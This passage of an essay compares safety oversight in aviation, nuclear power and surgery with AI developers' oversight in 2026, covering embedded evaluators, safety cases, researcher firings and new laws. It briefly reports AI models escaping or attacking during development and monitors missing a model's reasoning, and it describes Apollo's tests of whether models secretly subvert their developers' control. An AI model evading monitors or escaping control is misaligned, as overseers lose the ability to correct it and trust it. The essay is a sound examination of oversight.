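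A reporting system can also fail because it is tedious to use. Sedlar and colleagues describe a hospital where the online form was difficult and even simple problems took a long time to process. Staff stopped reporting common faults, and those faults became a normal part of the job.

Even a well-designed confidential reporting system depends on people noticing that something is wrong. People who regard a shortcut as normal see nothing to report, and the FAA's immunity doesn't protect them if they take it deliberately. Confidential reporting is therefore better at finding unfamiliar hazards than habitual shortcuts.

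### The Bedford crash and routine flight data

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people aboard died. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. They should have released the lock when they started the engines, then checked that the controls moved through their full range. That check would have shown them at once that the lock was still on.

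The aircraft's recorder stored data from earlier flights. The same two pilots had failed to complete the control check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs, according to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

Skipping the check did no harm as long as the crew remembered the lock. If, for illustration, they forgot it once in every 1,000 flights, they would have had an 84% chance of making 175 flights without a check and without an accident. The NTSB suggests that crews who repeat a check for years without ever finding a fault come to think it unimportant and may drop it. It calls the growing gap between written procedure and actual practice "procedural drift".

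The usual safeguards did not stop the drift. The company required its pilots to use checklists, and its owners had warned in writing that wilful disregard of procedures could lead to dismissal. But the chief pilot, whose job was to enforce the rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The two flew almost exclusively with each other for years, so no newcomer was there to ask why they skipped the check. The company had also passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors judged checklist use from simulator sessions and did not watch a real flight.

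The recorder had the evidence, but the company had no programme for analysing it. Automatic records can catch a habit like this because the standard stays the same. A full check means moving each control surface all the way in both directions, on the first flight and on the 175th. The data also cover every flight, so nobody has to decide whether an event is unusual enough to report, and pilots can't hide the habit by doing full checks only when an inspector is present.

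#### How common the habit was

The NTSB thought the Bedford crew might not be unusual and asked the industry to find out. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, analysed 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015 and published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). Crews made only a partial check on 15.6% of flights and no valid check on 2.0%.

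The first figure may overstate the problem, because a check counted as partial if just one control surface did not move far enough, and manufacturers describe the procedure differently. But only 1% of business operators had a programme to monitor flight data. Those operators were probably more careful than the rest, so industry-wide rates may have been higher. The Bedford pilots were far worse than average, though the average could include a few crews who skipped the check nearly every time.

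The study also found that other crews skipped the check entirely on an average of 2.8% of flights before the fatal crash and about half that afterwards. The rate fell to a low of 0.9% in October 2014, but by December 2015, three months after the NTSB published its full findings, it had risen again to 2.0%. The rate of partial checks hardly changed. Even a disaster in their own industry, with a simple cause and an easy remedy, seems to have improved pilots' compliance only modestly, and in part temporarily.

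Crews skipped or shortened the check on more than one flight in six, even though every aircraft in the study belonged to a monitoring programme. Recording these lapses does not end the habit unless someone raises it with the crew.

Many airlines have monitored flight data for years, but crews still continue 97% of unstable approaches, according to data cited by the NTSB. In an unstable approach, the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high to land safely, and most airlines tell crews to abandon the landing and try again. Crews may have come to accept an unsafe practice, or the rule may be stricter than it needs to be. An airline can use its landing data to find out which, and then either enforce the rule or openly change it. If it does neither, pilots learn that they can ignore written limits.

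### Peer review after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry attached consequences to its reviewers' findings. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began in March 1979 when a valve stuck open, and misleading instruments led the operators to make the situation worse. Barkett and colleagues point out that operators had grown used to handling minor faults without reporting or analysing them. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

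That December, the companies that owned US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong reason to police one another, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, who know what good work looks like and where people cut corners. The team watches the plant's staff at work and judges them against standards stricter than the legal minimum.

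INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company faces embarrassment in front of rivals. A poor rating can also raise the company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes ratings into account. Unlike ASRS, INPO can therefore put pressure on a company that ignores a warning.

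The best evidence for this system is the fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns, which occur when a reactor's protection system detects a problem. The average US reactor had about seven in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much. Every US plant joined, so there is no comparison group, and government rules and equipment improved over the same period. Owners also wanted fewer shutdowns because they lose revenue while a reactor is idle.

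A reactor can run without interruption and still be dangerous. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole was about the size of a football, and only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

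Staff had seen the signs for years. Dried acid and rust had built up on the lid, and workers had left some of it there after inspections. The filters in the plant's radiation monitors normally lasted about a month, but they were clogging so quickly that staff changed them every day or two. Staff treated this as a maintenance chore, much as NASA had treated foam damage to its tiles.

INPO's reviewers and the government's inspectors at the plant both missed the corrosion. Small leaks of boric acid were familiar at reactors of this type, which may explain why experienced visitors were not alarmed by the deposits. Reviewers from the same industry know where to look, but they may share its idea of what is normal. In response, INPO paid more attention to safety culture and published principles for it in 2004.

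### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated oversight

INPO's reviewers at least came from outside the company they were judging, unlike the Boeing employees who checked much of the 737 MAX for the FAA. The FAA had good reasons to delegate this work. A manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than any official can, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to do all the checks itself. It had also delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer.

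The arrangement failed to stop a series of small decisions about the MAX from adding up to a dangerous design. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and updated the existing 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. An update also spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. But the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

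Barkett and colleagues, drawing on a congressional investigation and later books and articles, say that Boeing at first meant its MCAS software to act only in rare, steep climbs. Boeing later gave the software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

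The FAA had another chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it assumed that new instructions to pilots would control the risk while Boeing changed the software. Delegation doesn't explain this decision, because the FAA made the estimate itself.

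The Bedford crash also involved a less well-known certification failure. The jet's gust lock was supposed to stop the throttle levers from moving far enough for take-off. Gulfstream had used engineering drawings to show that the design met the rules, and nobody had tested whether it worked. After the crash, investigators tested nine other aircraft of the same type and found that the levers moved three to four times as far as intended with the lock on. If the mechanism had worked, the aircraft could not have gathered much speed, and the pilots would almost certainly have noticed in time that the lock was on. A physical test of one aircraft before certification might have prevented the crash, which killed seven people.

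### Checklists in the operating theatre

Researchers have tested surgical checklists more rigorously than any of the other measures. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items and requires the team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count.

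In 2009, Haynes and colleagues published a study of the checklist in eight hospitals in rich and poor countries. They followed about 3,700 patients before the hospitals adopted it and about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared each hospital only with its own past, so other improvements may have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

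A larger test came from Ontario, which from 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The margin of error runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise in the odds of dying, so this result doesn't show that checklists are useless. But a halving of deaths, as in the eight-hospital study, is very unlikely in Ontario. Fewer patients were dying there to begin with, so a checklist had less room to help.

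The hospitals also measured their own compliance and reported using the checklist almost every time. But a hospital can report full compliance even when a nurse ticks every box without the surgeon stopping to listen. The Bedford pilots could also have claimed full compliance if their company had relied on a form instead of a recorder.

A smaller trial in Norway, published in 2015, supports the view that a checklist helps when teams actually use it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% after researchers introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. The random order makes it less likely that some other change explains the drop. Deaths also fell, but the trial was too small to show whether the checklist was the reason.

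Pilots have used checklists for much longer than surgeons and have found the same weakness. A checklist can prevent drift in other tasks, but people can also drift in how they use it. The NTSB recommends that one pilot read each item aloud, both verify it, and the other respond. A pilot who had flown with the Bedford captain said the captain had memorized the checklists and did not normally ask for them. In an earlier NTSB study of major accidents in which crews had made errors, ten happened at take-off, and in six of those the crew had skipped a checklist or done it badly.

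### Which measures have the best evidence

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checklists | Fewer complications in a randomized trial, fewer deaths in eight hospitals | No clear benefit when Ontario introduced them everywhere |
| 2 | Flight-data monitoring | Direct measurement of 143,756 flights | Finds drift but doesn't correct it |
| 3 | Peer review | Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one | No comparison group, and reviewers missed Davis-Besse |
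| 4 | Confidential reporting | More than 6,350 alerts by 2017 | Nobody has measured how many accidents it prevented |

Checklists rank first because researchers have tested their effect on actual harm, in one case by assigning them at random. The evidence for flight-data monitoring shows that recorders can reveal a hidden habit, but the business-jet study didn't test whether showing crews their own data would change their behavior. Peer review ranks above confidential reporting because an outcome at least improved while peer review was in force, even if other causes contributed.

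Flight-data monitoring would move to first place if the measures were ranked by how well they detect normalization of deviance, because the other three depend on the judgement of people whose own standards may have drifted. Reporting might also be more valuable than its rank suggests, because airline crashes are so rare that even a very good reporting system's effect on them would be hard to measure.

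Sedlar and colleagues propose experiments with written scenarios, in which researchers change one factor, such as production pressure, and see how workers respond. These would be cheap and could show what makes people tolerate more risk, but workers' written answers may not match what a crew does after 175 uneventful flights. The Norwegian method would be a better test. A company could introduce a measure in one department at a time, in random order, and use automatic records to see whether people followed the rules more closely.

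## Which of these checks AI developers have adopted

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had adopted versions of most of these measures, but often without the feature that made the originals work. For example, the Navy's and the nuclear industry's reviewers have some power over the people they check, while outside reviewers of AI models can usually only write a report, parts of which the developer may redact before publication.

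### Who can stop a release

Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff at AI companies report through managers who have no launch date to meet. These managers could delay or halt a release, and the executives under pressure to ship could not overrule them.

The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But company leaders make the ordinary decisions, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the head of safety systems could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra if Altman had wanted to release it.

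Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had caused it. Such a delay is rarer than one that responds to an incident, as OpenAI's pauses did after break-ins and escapes. But it was still voluntary, and Anthropic's managers could have decided against it.

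Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He wants Congress to require them to. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, including independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, though Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

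### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from a company's internal use of a model, and many depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

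Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would accept such evaluators, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would too. Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training. The company did not name a partner or set terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

METR and Redwood Research had already tried a small version that summer, when each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers had no right to reveal the redactions on their own.

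On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups.

| Group | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
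| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms are better than those from the summer. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee.

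The evaluators still have far less access than employees do, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the two levels of access "not comparable". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. AI companies legitimately worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival.

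None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a more serious gap that Mowshowitz also notes. That check is the one most likely to reveal normalization of deviance. METR had asked to study internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. Such a study might have explained why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, but METR's first assessment covers a single training run.

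By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of withholding promised access by limiting the assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could request more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

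Anthropic is further along by its own account. InfoCom reports that it already works with evaluators who have access inside the company.

### Safety cases for models in training

OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that its systems are acceptably safe, and says the November assessments complement them. Transluce will be able to read some of the documentation.

Apollo's assignment shows what such an argument looks like. It will test four claims:

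1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards it, monitors would notice.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If monitors catch only one attempt in ten, a clean record leaves room for about ten times as many attempts as it would if they caught them all. A monitor that read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did about that badly in one of OpenAI's tests. Evidence from the model's actions could partly make up for this.

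Writing the safety argument down helps readers see which claim is weakest. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its safety case is good enough to continue training, whereas the Navy can't certify a submarine if the evidence for a weld is missing.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

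Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

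Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes posts from September in which Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad that he could say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated public criticism from both men, at least for a few weeks. That tolerance may not have extended to sharing information with evaluators, and OpenAI has not published what it says the three disclosed. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI fired them for a real breach of confidentiality or used such a breach as a pretext.

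Whatever the answer, staff who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outside evaluators will probably say less to the next evaluators. Aviation's reporting system avoids this problem because pilots are told in advance exactly which admissions it protects. OpenAI could similarly publish a list of what staff may tell METR or Apollo.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies deal with dissent before it reaches this point by documenting each safety objection, answering it in writing, and referring it to someone outside the management chain that wants to ship. In their three accident cases, people had objected through the proper channels and managers had followed proper procedures in overruling them. If Thiokol's managers had been required to answer Boisjoly in writing, they would have had to explain why his photographs didn't matter, though they could still have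 ignored his warning.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the Act doesn't require them to use any.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to bring out that behavior. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether a similar attack would have to be reported. The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities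 or to responsible people in the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it might not protect someone in Korbak's position.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. This exception avoids redundant evaluations, but it also means judging a new model against an earlier one, and earlier models have been an unreliable guide to later ones.

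Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI cited the accord because it requires less than Altman had promised.

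Courts may obtain more information than evaluators can, because they can compel a company to produce internal records and evaluators such as METR and Apollo cannot. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

| Measure | What made it work elsewhere | AI counterpart | Status in December 2026 |
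|---|---|---|---|
| Independent power to stop | Navy safety officials could halt certification | OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch | Company policy |
| Outside inspection | INPO watched staff at work, and bad ratings cost money | Embedded evaluators | In use, voluntary |
| Evidence before proceeding | Missing records blocked certification | OpenAI's safety cases | In use, judged by OpenAI |
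| Automatic records | Recorders covered every flight | OpenAI's monitoring of training and tests that use tools | In use, voluntary |
| Incident reports | NASA, not the regulator, received reports, and pilots had some immunity | Reports to California, New York and the EU | Binding for serious incidents, in New York from January 2027 |
| Protection of dissent | Navy officials had to confirm they had discussed it | California's whistleblower protection | Binding but narrow |
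| Pause before building on a new model | No direct equivalent | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised |

### Positive evidence at every stage

Many developers now release a model in stages, first to a few partners and then to the public. Barkett and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much if the next stage goes ahead by default, because whoever wants to wait must then show that there is a problem. They would allow a model to advance only on positive evidence of safety, and they want enforceable criteria for withdrawing it. Earlier releases would count as "precedent rather than proof", so each new generation would need its own evidence.

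They also recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before launch that the model has caused a disaster and work out which decisions led to it. A pre-mortem requires few resources and might have helped the staff who handled OpenAI's June alert.

#### No settled standard

AI developers are still writing their rules, while aircraft designers have decades of experience behind theirs. Barkett and colleagues point out that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, which makes drift harder to notice. Accusing developers of deviating from a standard can also seem unfair when the rules are still being written, and Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly at all.

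Auditors need a standard to audit against, so the lack of agreement on how safe a model should be limits what they can do now. But developers' own frameworks and promises are definite enough for a start, and the evaluators at OpenAI could have checked compliance with those without waiting for such agreement.

#### Evidence that may not exist

Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, but nobody can calculate what a frontier model will choose to do. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, David Robinson, who had called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants, described alignment as a science problem rather than an engineering one, because "we don't know how". If he is right, strictly requiring positive evidence of safety would prevent any release of the most capable models.

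Some people would welcome a halt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

The demand is more practical for narrower claims. The Navy kept the scope of its submarine rules narrow, and an AI developer could likewise begin with containment. Engineers can test whether an agent can reach the internet even if they can't prove what it would do there. For broader claims about a model's intentions, companies could at least admit that they are relying on judgement when they release it. Barkett and colleagues would treat research into models' internal workings as a prerequisite for safety, since it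 might eventually provide evidence for those broader claims.

#### Losing the lead

If a careful company waits for evidence, a less careful one may overtake it. In 2026 OpenAI released its flagship models eight to eleven weeks apart, so a six-week delay like Anthropic's is more than half the time between those releases.

Amodei proposes binding every American developer by law and tightening export controls on China, which would give American companies more time to be careful. He regards his rules as a minimum and would let states go further. His proposal deals with domestic rivals better than foreign ones, since the extra time depends on controls that China will try to evade. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A leading company does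 have something to gain from a general slowdown, which is a reason to let someone else set the pace but doesn't justify leaving it to the market.

#### Audits as routine

Barkett and colleagues warn that more rules won't be enough, because normalization happens through people who follow the rules. INPO's reviewers missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of a checklist that brought no clear benefit. An evaluator may also become reluctant to criticize a company that decides whether to invite it back. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developer.

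Nightingale, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, expects that Apollo "will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion" in OpenAI's pilot, according to Infobae. An inconclusive result would block certification in the Navy's system, but the published terms don't prevent OpenAI from releasing its next model after such a report. Later evaluators may then accept the pilot's limited access as the usual arrangement.
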